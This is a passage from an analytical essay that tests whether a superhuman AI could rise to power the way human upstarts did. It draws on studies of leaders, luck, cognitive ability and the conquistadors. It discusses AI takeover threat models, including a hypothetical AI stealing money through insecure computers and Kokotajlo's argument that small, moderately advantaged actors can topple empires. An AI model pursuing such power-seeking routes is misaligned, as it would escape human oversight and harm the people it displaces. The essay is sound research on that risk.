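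Winning may improve later performance even if it doesn't bring a better army. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) had pairs of people compete in best-of-three contests in which chance partly decided each round, and found that winning the first round improved performance in the second. A government can't remove the effects of early luck by promoting generals more carefully, because even the best promotion policy makes them last. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows mathematically that an organization trying to pick the abler of two people should favour the one who did well early, even when luck affects results far more than the difference in ability does. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that if luck carries over from one round to the next and is occasionally enormous, the average skill of the survivors may rise at first and then fall as rounds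 are added.

A success after a failure can be stronger evidence of ability than a second success. In one example in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell and colleagues assume that half of all people are able. Able people have a 60 percent chance of succeeding at first, and the others have a 40 percent chance. These chances rise to 70 and 59.5 percent after a success, and fall to 50 and 5 percent after a failure. Someone who succeeds twice then has a 64 percent probability of being able, compared with 87 percent for someone who fails and then succeeds. In the music market, too, when two songs ended with the same market share, the one that had been less popular among the first 30 listeners tended to be better. But the pattern reverses if even able people can do little without resources, because a success after a failure is then mostly luck.

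By this standard, the best evidence of Napoleon's skill comes from early and late in his career. In 1796, he took over about 40,000 hungry, badly equipped men in Italy and beat larger Austrian and Piedmontese forces. His victories of 1805 are weaker evidence, because by then he was an emperor with about 200,000 soldiers and marshals he had chosen. In February 1814, after disastrous defeats in Russia and at Leipzig, he beat parts of a larger Prussian and Russian army four times in six days with about 30,000 men. Chance is unlikely to explain those wins, but the allies still took Paris at the end of March, and Napoleon abdicated in April.

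## Do individual leaders change history?

Napoleon's campaigns are good evidence that he was an outstanding general, but they don't show how different Europe would have been without him. If some other general would have taken power and done much the same things, Napoleon's skill made little difference to history. Philosophers and historians have argued about such cases since the nineteenth century, and in the last twenty years or so economists and political scientists have found ways to measure part of the effect that leaders have.

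### Great men and the societies that make them

In *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle took the extreme position that the history of the world is just the biography of its great men, such as Muhammad, Luther, Cromwell and Napoleon. In his view, everyone else lives with the results of what these men thought and did.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer objected in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that the great man himself needs explaining. Such a man can change his society only after it has formed him, because he gets his language, knowledge, tools and followers from it.

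The American psychologist William James, in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), accused Spencer's school of confusing remote causes with useful ones. In his example, a man dines at a table of thirteen and dies months later after slipping on an icy doorstep. The dinner is one of the countless events that led to the fall, but anyone who wants to prevent another death should put ashes on the ice.

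James took his theory from Darwin, who separated the causes that produce an unusual animal from the causes that preserve it. Tall trees help a giraffe born with a long neck to survive, but they don't cause it to be born with one. In the same way, James argued, geniuses are born for physiological reasons unrelated to what their society needs, and the society then "adopts or rejects" them. A genius who is adopted changes the society, as the European rabbit changed New Zealand.

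James thought that a genius could succeed only in the right circumstances. "Cromwell and Napoleon need their revolutions", he wrote, and he thought John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century. In terms of the earlier formula *f*(*s*, *c*), extra skill may add a great deal of power in some circumstances and none in others. But James could support his view only with thought experiments, such as asking what Germany would have become if Bismarck had died in his cradle.

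The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov defended the opposite view in *The Role of the Individual in History* (1898). He argued that by 1799 the French middle class wanted a general who would restore order. The politician Sieyès first had General Joubert in mind, and considered others after Joubert died in battle that August. Plekhanov thought Sieyès would have found someone else if Bonaparte had died too. In his view, we overrate Napoleon because, by taking power, he stopped the other generals from showing what they could have done with it. Plekhanov conceded that another general might have fought fewer wars, but denied that the final outcome of the Revolution would have been the opposite.

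Friedrich Engels had gone further and claimed that whenever such a man was needed, one appeared. His evidence was selected on success, because a country that needed a Napoleon and never got one would not be on his list. Plekhanov's example is better evidence because Sieyès considered the other candidates before anyone knew who would win.

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished between *eventful* and *event-making* men. An eventful man is someone whose actions changed the course of history. An event-making man is an eventful man who did this through outstanding intelligence, will or character, and not just because of the position he happened to be in. The Dutch boy of the legend, who saves his town by putting a finger in the leaking dike, is eventful, but almost any passer-by could have done the same. Hook's main example of an event-making man was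 Lenin, without whom, he argued, there would have been no October Revolution.

Premise 2 of the argument from upstarts, that upstarts' own abilities explain much of their success, requires them to have been event-making people. Showing that history would have gone differently without them isn't enough.

### Leaders who died in office

A bad economy can bring a leader down, so comparing economic growth before and after a change of leader isn't enough to measure the leader's effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of a heart attack has nothing to do with the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Economists call this a natural experiment, because chance, rather than a researcher, determines when the leader changes. As a check, Jones and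 Olken tried to predict the deaths from earlier growth and could not.

They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000 in a dataset covering 130 countries. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some successors did better and others did worse, so the average change was close to zero. The test is whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. *J* is the average squared change in growth around a death, divided by the figure that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1, but it was 1.31.

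If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, the effect *θ* of one SD of leader quality follows from

*θ*² = (*J* − 1) × *σ*² / *T*,

where *σ* is the SD of annual growth (6 percentage points) and *T* is the number of years on each side (five). This gives a *θ* of about 1.5 percentage points. Under a leader who is one SD better than average, a country would be about 16 percent richer after ten years than under an average one.

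Mozambique is one of the more dramatic cases. Its economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. As with any single case, the change might be a coincidence.

The main weakness is the small number of deaths. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time on one statistical test and 2 percent on the other. A sudden death may also disrupt a country whoever takes over, which might explain some of the apparent effect of leaders. Jones and Olken tried to avoid this by also skipping the first year or two after the death, but the evidence was then weaker on one of the tests.

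Jones and Olken also studied assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2007, final version 2009). Assassins don't strike at random times, but whether they hit is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They compared hits with misses among the 251 attempts in which the assassin used the weapon.

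Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt to assassinate one failed. The difference remained after ten years but was much smaller after twenty. Whether an assassination attempt succeeded had no detectable effect on whether a new war began.

The comparison can't show how much of the 13 points comes from the deaths and how much from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives may crack down on opponents. A more speculative analysis in the same paper attributes most of the effect to the deaths. Even if that is right, the autocrats were only eventful in Hook's sense. Removing one may open up a regime because nobody else commands the same loyalty, even if the leader had no unusual talent.

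### Shuffling the terms of office

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a method that also uses leaders who leave office alive, as most do. They first had to account for the fact that leaders can seem to matter when they don't. When they randomly shuffled the terms of American mayors, who was mayor still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment. This happens because cities differ and their economies change slowly, so any mayor whose term coincides with a boom looks good.

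Berry and Fowler calculate how much of the variation in an outcome the real leaders appear to explain. They then shuffle the order of leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term, and repeat the calculation. Only the excess over the shuffled results counts as evidence that leaders matter. In data on economic growth from 1876 to 2010, the real leaders appeared to explain 27.5 percent of the variation, and the shuffled ones 24.4 percent on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles appeared to explain more than the real order did.

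Simulations suggested that a gap of this size would arise if leaders accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation above average would then raise annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Jones and Olken had found almost the same figure with a different method and far fewer leaders, which makes both results more believable.

The results for other kinds of leaders varied a lot. Coaches explained 21 to 30 percent of the variation in their teams' wins in six American sports competitions. Mayors had no detectable effect on jobs or crime, and chief executives had a clear effect on only one of nine measures of their companies' performance.

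The method can be biased if good results keep leaders in office, although Berry and Fowler's simulations suggest that this bias is small. It also measures only differences among the people who got the job. If companies choose their chief executives carefully, those they choose may all be about equally good, like the Wisconsin school superintendents March studied, even though replacing one of them with a random person could be a disaster.

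Knowing that leaders matter in general doesn't tell us which of them were good. Berry and Fowler found that no professional football coach's record could be confidently distinguished from luck during the first four seasons. *Leader Value Added* (2020), by the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings, estimated individual national leaders' effects on growth and found that few were statistically significant. Average growth during a leader's time in office was "largely useless" as a guide to the leader's real contribution.

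### Inbred monarchs

Unlike these studies, *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) measured leaders' abilities. It covers 339 reigns of European monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, and starts from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who had graded monarchs as capable, incapable or in between.

Woods had also graded how well each state did, and someone who knows that a reign went well is likely to think the monarch able. Ottinger and Voigtländer avoided this problem by using inbreeding. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children, and the eldest son usually inherited the throne whether he was able or not. Carlos II of Spain, who didn't talk until he was four, was the child of an uncle and niece, but earlier marriages between relatives made him slightly more inbred than a child of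 siblings would normally be.

In the 209 reigns with data on inbreeding and territory, one standard deviation more inbreeding in the ruler went with 0.29 standard deviations less ability and a loss of about 4.7 percent of the state's territory. If inbreeding affected territory only by reducing the ruler's ability, one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 16 percent (4.7 / 0.29) per reign. By the same reasoning, it increased the number of people living in the state's towns by 14 percent.

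The argument is weakest in assuming that inbreeding affected state performance only through rulers' cognitive ability, because inbreeding can also damage health and temperament. Ottinger and Voigtländer's exploratory analysis suggests that about three quarters of the effect came through cognitive ability, but their measures of each trait were imperfect.

The harm also came mainly from the most inbred 30 percent of monarchs. The study is therefore better evidence of the damage an incapable ruler can do than of what a brilliant ruler adds over a competent one. It gives no direct evidence about ability beyond the human range.

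### Leaders with a free hand

All four studies found that leaders mattered more where institutions constrained them less.

| Study | Weakly constrained leaders | Strongly constrained leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken on deaths in office | One SD of quality changes growth by 2.1 points a year (29 autocrats) | No detectable effect (22 democratic leaders) |
| Jones and Olken on assassinations | Democracy 13 points more likely after a hit than after a miss | No detectable effect on institutions |
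| Berry and Fowler | Leaders explain about 23% of the variation in growth in lasting autocracies | Little evidence of any effect in lasting democracies |
| Ottinger and Voigtländer | Ability has a strong effect on territory and urban population | Almost no effect |

Before 1600, the English state, like those of France and Spain, did better under more capable monarchs. This relationship disappeared after 1600, as Parliament gained power over the Crown.

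The pattern is disputed. Easterly and Pennings found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may choose leaders who are more alike. If so, a good leader could still matter in a democracy. The evidence from monarchs avoids this second problem, because parliaments didn't usually choose the heir.

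### Ruling and rising

A leader may make an enormous difference in office without having got there by ability. The monarchs are the clearest example. Carlos II became king of Spain at four because his father had died, but his abilities greatly affected the country once he ruled it himself.

The studies show that leaders vary widely in how much difference they make once in office and, for monarchs, that this difference depends on ability. Premise 2 is about whether a person's chance of gaining office depends on ability, and none of the four studies measured that. Hitler's decisions after 1933 changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but we can't learn from them how much he owed his appointment as chancellor to talent and how much to the Depression.

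Evidence about people in power is somewhat relevant to how people rise, because those on their way up usually lead something already. Hitler had almost complete control of the Nazi Party from 1921, when it was still small. Sports coaches are perhaps the closest comparison in Berry and Fowler's data, since they run small organizations that compete for a clear prize. Coaches made a considerable difference, but a new coach usually takes over a team that already has players, money and a stadium, while the founder of a movement has to find people, money and a place to meet.

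The evidence on *E* applies more directly to an AI that doesn't have to rise to power because its owners put it in charge of a company, as in one of Sotala's scenarios. It suggests that limiting what the AI can do in that position would reduce the harm from a bad AI, but also the benefit from a good one.

### If someone else would have filled the place

Plekhanov's claim that another general would have replaced Napoleon seems to weaken the argument from upstarts. If several people could have done the job, the one who got it needed less exceptional ability. But the claim also implies that there was an opening for someone to fill. Plekhanov listed men whom the Revolution had raised from low positions. In 1789 the future marshals Murat and Soult were not yet officers, Lannes was a dyer and Jourdan was a pedlar. Whatever their talents, they would have had little chance of high command if the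 old order had lasted.

Suppose that in a crisis there is a 90 percent chance that someone will seize power, and that ten equally strong candidates are ready to do it. Each then has a 9 percent chance. If one of them dies, the others' chances rise to 10 percent each, so nobody is indispensable.

Suppose an eleventh candidate appears who is ten times as strong as each of the others, and everyone's chance is proportional to their strength. The newcomer has half of the total strength, and therefore half of the 90 percent chance that someone seizes power, which is 45 percent. In a quiet period, when there is only a 1 percent chance that anyone seizes power, the same newcomer's chance is 0.5 percent. So ability can matter a lot even if every past winner was replaceable, but it matters far more when there is an opening.

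A person also has to meet the requirements of the opening. Sieyès wanted a popular general whom soldiers would follow, so a brilliant mathematician would have been no use to him. Plekhanov argued that talented people can have a large influence only if their talent is the kind needed at the time and the social order doesn't block them. An AI far more capable than any general would still have to meet those requirements, or work through a person who did.

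If upstarts are replaceable, incumbents also have a harder time stopping them for good. After one is defeated, another can take its place, and may have learned from the first one's mistakes. If a company shut down an AI that had stolen money through badly secured computers, another AI could do the same until somebody secured the computers.

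## How much cognitive ability explains

Cognitive ability here means what intelligence tests measure, as distinct from charm, drive, courage or social position. To find out how much it improves a person's chance of gaining power, we need people who competed for their positions, unlike monarchs, and whose ability was tested before they won. The best such data come from Sweden, where the army tested almost every young man for decades.

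### Swedish politicians and company heads

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the army's scores for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who ran for national or municipal office between 1982 and 2010. The men took a written test of verbal, spatial, numerical and technical reasoning at 18 or 19, so later success can't have raised their scores. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored average or above and gave them a leadership score based on qualities such as initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

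The table converts the average scores of men in each group in 2011 into SD above the average Swedish man with a score.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who failed to win a council seat | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Municipal councillors | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 0.9 |
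| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Academic economists | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Cognitive ability rises with each level of political office, but even at the highest level it isn't very high. If scores are normally distributed, about 27 percent of men score above the average mayor. Doctors, who command almost nobody, score twice as far above the mean as mayors do. The groups rank differently on leadership scores, with company heads first and the economists about level with municipal councillors.

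Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings to test whether family wealth could explain both their high scores and their political careers. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their siblings was still 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, and the gap in leadership scores was 78 percent as large. The fathers of councillors and mayors had also earned close to the average. Ability evidently helps people without a privileged background win office, as we would expect from premise 2 of the argument from upstarts. But these politicians won office in a stable democracy, through parties that tended to put their abler candidates higher on the list.

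*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, with assets above about 1.3 billion dollars, scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and higher than 92 percent on a psychologist's rating of character, and was taller than 74 percent. In predicting who would run a company, the character rating got 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. A centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

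The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent on this weighted combination. More than 60,000 men scored higher than that, and almost none of them ever ran a large company. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of this premium. Founders resemble upstarts more than hired managers do, and they scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the heads of companies that no family controlled.

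These figures imply that about one man in 9,000 headed a large company, which allows a rough guess at how much skill matters. If all 1.3 million men had competed for those posts under the simple model of skill and luck, cognitive ability would have explained about 6 percent of the variance in outcomes, and the three traits together about 17 percent. The true shares among men who wanted such a job are probably higher, because the calculation treats men who never wanted one, such as doctors happy in their work, as having competed and failed.

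### Whether ability levels off at the top

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages and cognitive test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". The models of Denrell and Liu, in which luck dominates at the very top, would produce a pattern like this.

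The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. When Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, average ability kept rising with earnings, fastest near the top. The middle half of scores spanned only 0.9 SD among the top 1 percent of earners, compared with 1.5 SD among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution. A fuller study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same shape in Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. Very low scores were almost absent among the top earners. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different.

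The curve relating cognitive ability to earnings differs among the three countries more in shape than in height. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 percent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, so even there the typical top earner was bright but far from extraordinary.

Keuschnigg and his colleagues asked how able successful people are, which is relevant to premise 2. For premise 3, that a superhuman AI would have more of the abilities that helped upstarts, we should ask how successful able people are, because the premise matters only if extra ability brings extra success. In Terviö's data, average earnings rose with ability at every level, and more steeply near the top. But we can learn little about exceptional minds from these tests. The highest of the Swedish scale's nine grades includes everyone more than 1.75 SD above average, so a clever engineer and a once-in-a-century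 genius would get the same grade.

### The people nobody tested

None of these samples contains revolutionaries or usurpers. The men in them lived in rich, peaceful democracies and got their positions from voters, party committees, boards and employers.

The closest thing to a test of such people was in 1945, when the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg. Their IQs averaged 128, nearly 2 SD above the mean, and ranged from 106 for the propagandist Julius Streicher to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. But Hitler was dead by then, and several of the defendants, including Schacht, had been eminent before they served him. The results are at least as consistent with new regimes recruiting clever people as with clever people creating them.

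We can't easily guess whether ability matters more for usurpers or for Swedish mayors. Luck probably varies more in a revolution than in a municipal election, which would make ability less important. But the studies of leaders in office found that individuals made more difference where institutions constrained them less, and a usurper whose opponents have fled faces very few constraints.

### Intelligence without power

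Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), uses evidence of this kind to argue that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and Grace knows of no reason that a lead in intelligence must eventually outweigh a shortage of all of these. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule over them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

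But the chance of extreme success can rise with test scores much faster than average pay does. Suppose winners' test scores have the same bell-shaped distribution as everyone else's, but with an average *m* SD higher. Someone *x* SD above the population average is then e^(*mx*) times as likely to be a winner as an average person. For the heads of large Swedish companies, *m* is about 0.95, so a man with an IQ of 130 (2 SD above average) would be nearly seven times as likely as an average man to become one. His chance would still be only about one in 2,100, so Grace is right that clever people don't generally end up in charge.

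Grace also doubts that one very intelligent mind could do the work of a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined the project, but he didn't make the remaining work quick. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person might similarly contribute a lot to one research project without overtaking all human research. This is a good objection to scenarios in which one slightly superhuman program quickly invents decisive weapons. It is weaker against scenarios in which thousands of copies work together, which Grace allows could make great progress.

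The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different objection, about what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), he recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that the most intelligent people in the world must then be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If we define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are no longer the most intelligent, since, as Patel puts it, "the physicists are not running the world".

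This ambiguity can undermine the argument from upstarts. If "superhuman intelligence" means a superhuman ability to get one's way, premise 3 is true by definition, but then we can't assume that a program with superhuman results in mathematics and coding has that ability. Patel points out that developers make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and doubts that skill at these tasks is strongly related to power.

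The Stalin example doesn't refute the broad definition, though. Stalin achieved his goals with the Soviet state at his disposal, and an *ability* to achieve goals should mean what someone can do from many different starting points. In a Swedish village in 1950, he might have risen no higher than the parish council. In the formula *f*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is skill and *c* is everything else, Patel's opponent inferred *s* from the result without accounting for *c*.

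Patel thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. The firms' success would still transfer enormous power to machines or their owners, but it would hardly be a rise from obscurity.

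### Is the human range too narrow?

Defenders of the argument can reply that all these data compare humans with other humans. People have much the same brains, so the differences between them may be too small to show what a much larger one would do. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, but a player four metres tall would have a large advantage over the others.

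The Swedish figures show how a weak effect can add up when the difference in ability is large. By the same formula, someone 6 SD above average would be about 300 times as likely as an average man to head a large company, with a chance of roughly one in 50. But this estimate extends a curve far beyond the data, and the Nordic studies differ on its shape even within the human range.

Grace answers the narrow-range reply with chess ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points. A casual adult player might have a rating of 800. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, reached 2,882 in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,600, although their ratings come from separate lists and aren't strictly comparable. The human range in chess is therefore about 2,100 points wide, three times the gap between Carlsen and the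 programs. If people also differ this much in other mental skills, we have already seen that large advantages in intelligence don't usually make people rulers.

This is a fair answer to the claim that all humans are nearly alike, but chess ratings also support the other side. Carlsen would score only about 2 percent against an opponent rated 700 points above him, so a machine can be just outside the human range and still win almost every time. The width of the human range in chess also depends heavily on practice. A champion has studied for thousands of hours more than a beginner, whereas IQ tests are meant to measure something that people can't easily study for.

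Chess also differs from politics because both players start with the same pieces. In a slow game, a grandmaster who starts with an extra queen should beat the best program in the world. An AI that begins with no money, allies or legal rights is like a player missing several pieces, and ratings from even games don't measure how much skill would make up for that disadvantage.

The other way to look beyond the human range is to compare species, as Scott Alexander does with lions and humans. Grace objects that humans became powerful by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations, not through individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in America today can order drinks from across the ocean. But an AI can read much of what humans have accumulated, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems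 would be better than people at extracting that information and at coordinating with one another.

Some tasks may also leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, for example. But Grace suspects that most important tasks leave plenty of room above the human level, particularly contests (seizing power is one), where a player only has to be better than the opponent.

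### Careers and charm

Ability and high position are weakly connected partly because some able people prefer other work. The doctors in the Swedish data seem to be an example, since they had the highest scores and chose a career that doesn't lead to high office. But preferences leave much of the weakness unexplained, because few of the able men who chose management reached the top. Adams and colleagues found that about 18,000 men, roughly a third of those with a better combination of traits than the median large-company head, went into management. Only about one in 250 of these managers headed a large company during the seven years of the study, although about 3,600 ran smaller ones.

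The reply may work better for coups and revolutions. A gifted person with good prospects has a lot to lose by joining a conspiracy, so the people who try may be mostly those with little to lose. In that case, we could learn little from their average talent about how much talent helps. An AI that wanted power would not be drawn away by a career such as medicine. Still, if clever people stay out of conspiracies because they think the odds are terrible, their judgement is some evidence about the odds.

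Another reply is that charm and leadership are also products of the brain, so a mind that is superhuman in every respect would have them too. Alexander relies on this when he uses Hitler as an example of merely human persuasive skill. Ability does look more important when it includes social skill. In the Swedish companies, the character rating had nearly twice the weight of the cognitive score, and the two together described company heads better than either alone.

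But in people, social skill and cognitive ability are only loosely connected. The correlation between leadership and cognitive scores in Dal Bó's data was 0.34, so one explains about 11 percent of the variance in the other. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) found in *Evolving Returns to Personality* that extraverts tend to have less education and more work experience, while cognitive ability leads to more education and high-paying jobs. We therefore can't infer from an AI's brilliance at mathematics that it has social skill, and have to test for that separately, as experiments on persuasion do.

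The Swedish psychologists also gave credit for persistence, calm under stress and initiative, which aren't skills. A program might have some of these qualities simply because it doesn't get tired. Its developers can encourage or discourage others, such as initiative, in training.

### Small edges over many rounds

A small advantage can become a large one if it applies again and again. Casinos live on an edge of a few percent. Imagine an upstart who holds one unit of resources in a world that contains 128, and who fights a series of contests for one unit each until it has either everything or nothing. If *p* is its chance of winning each contest and *q* = 1 − *p*, its chance of ending up with everything is

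(1 − *q*/*p*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)¹²⁸)

whenever *p* isn't exactly one half. With even odds in every contest, the chance is 1 in 128, or 0.8 percent. If the upstart wins 55 percent of contests, it is about 18 percent.

A slight edge multiplies the upstart's chance of success by more than twenty. The upstart still fails four times out of five, usually very early, because one defeat at the start is enough to finish it. The edge helps this much only when there are many small contests. If the upstart has to stake everything each time, as in a putsch, it must double its holdings seven times in a row. A 55 percent chance of winning each contest then raises its overall chance only from 0.8 to 1.5 percent.

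For humans, the data already include much of this compounding. The Nordic researchers compared tests taken at around 18 to 20 with earnings between 35 and 45, so ability had about twenty years to compound, and its link to earnings was still modest. Early luck compounds too, as it did for the songs in the music-market experiment. An AI could go through far more rounds of compounding than a person in the same time, at least in contests inside a computer. Elections and training soldiers would take as long as they always have. And if an AI's winnings go to the company that owns it, as Grace expects they often will, the AI has nothing of its own to reinvest.

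### How far ahead anyone can see

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a more specific reason to doubt that superhuman intelligence would bring superhuman power. In their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they argue that extra thinking power helps less the further ahead one plans, because the world is unpredictable. A chess program has fixed rules and complete information about the board, but a strategist planning ten years ahead has neither. An AI might therefore be far better than people at short tasks without being much better at long-range strategy, especially against people who have AI tools.

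Weather forecasting shows how severe such a limit can be. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially, which limits how much a better computer can improve the forecast. Suppose the errors in some forecast double every month. Making the initial information a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Nobody knows whether politics behaves like this, but small accidents have changed the course of wars and revolutions. In 1939, for example, bad weather made Hitler leave a Munich beer hall early, shortly before a bomb meant for him exploded.

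One way to look for a limit on foresight is to have AI systems and professional forecasters predict the same events. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given everything that anybody could find out, no forecaster can do better on average than to say 70 percent. A tie could mean that both groups had reached this limit, or that the AI systems were still improving and happened to be level with the professionals at the time. Later contests would help to distinguish the two. If AI systems kept improving at other tasks while their forecasting scores stayed level with the professionals', a limit would become more likely. If they pulled clearly ahead, the human level wasn't the limit.

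Even a confirmed ceiling in such forecasting contests wouldn't settle the argument about strategy. A contest that gives results within months tests only short-range foresight, but Barak and Edelman's claim is mainly about longer plans, and a useful comparison of those would take years. A strategist, unlike a forecaster, can also act to make events more predictable, for instance by bribing a guard instead of estimating when he will fall asleep.

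Upstarts may not need long-range foresight. In 1917 Lenin recognized an opportunity he hadn't foreseen and acted faster than his rivals, which requires looking only weeks or months ahead. Over periods that short, Barak and Edelman's argument gives much less reason to expect that people could keep up with a machine.

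## Small expeditions that overthrew empires

Hernán Cortés had even less foresight than Lenin. When he landed in Mexico in 1519, he had heard only rumours of a rich empire inland and knew little about how its people fought. About two years later, its capital was in ruins and its last ruler was his prisoner. Kokotajlo bases an argument about AI on this conquest and two others from the same period: Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean.

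He was answering a view he attributed to Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be conqueror must therefore start out as something like a great power, or outgrow everyone else for a while. An AI in a laboratory has very few resources, so it would need "god-like" intelligence or technology, as Kokotajlo put it in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

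Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. They had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, and their technology and cunning were better but not enormously so. They also knew little about the places they invaded and fought each other. He doubts that luck or genius explains three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades. He attributes them to a moderate lead in technology combined with skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests.

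### From 500 men to the fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) reports that his licence allowed him only to explore the land and bring captives back to Cuba. When he decided to conquer, he became a rebel against Cuba's governor. He sent one ship to Spain to win the king's approval and disabled the others so that nobody could turn back. He left some men at a new settlement called Veracruz and marched inland.

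In September 1519 Cortés reached Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first, then became his allies. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, credits them with supplying tens of thousands of warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge.

In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, who led the empire. The city had more than 200,000 inhabitants. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage within about a week and ruled through him for over five months.

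In the spring of 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez arrived from Cuba with about twice as many men as Cortés and orders to arrest him. Cortés left part of his force in Tenochtitlan, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile, the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged in his quarters. On the night of 30 June, his army fled along the causeways, losing between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

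The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox, which had come with Narváez's fleet, reached Tenochtitlan in September or October and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, after a reign of eighty days. By the end of April 1521, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 guns. His shipbuilder had also made 13 small warships for the lake around the city. Kokotajlo estimates that there were between 80,000 and 200,000 allied indigenous warriors at the final siege. The city surrendered on 13 August.

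### Pizarro and Afonso

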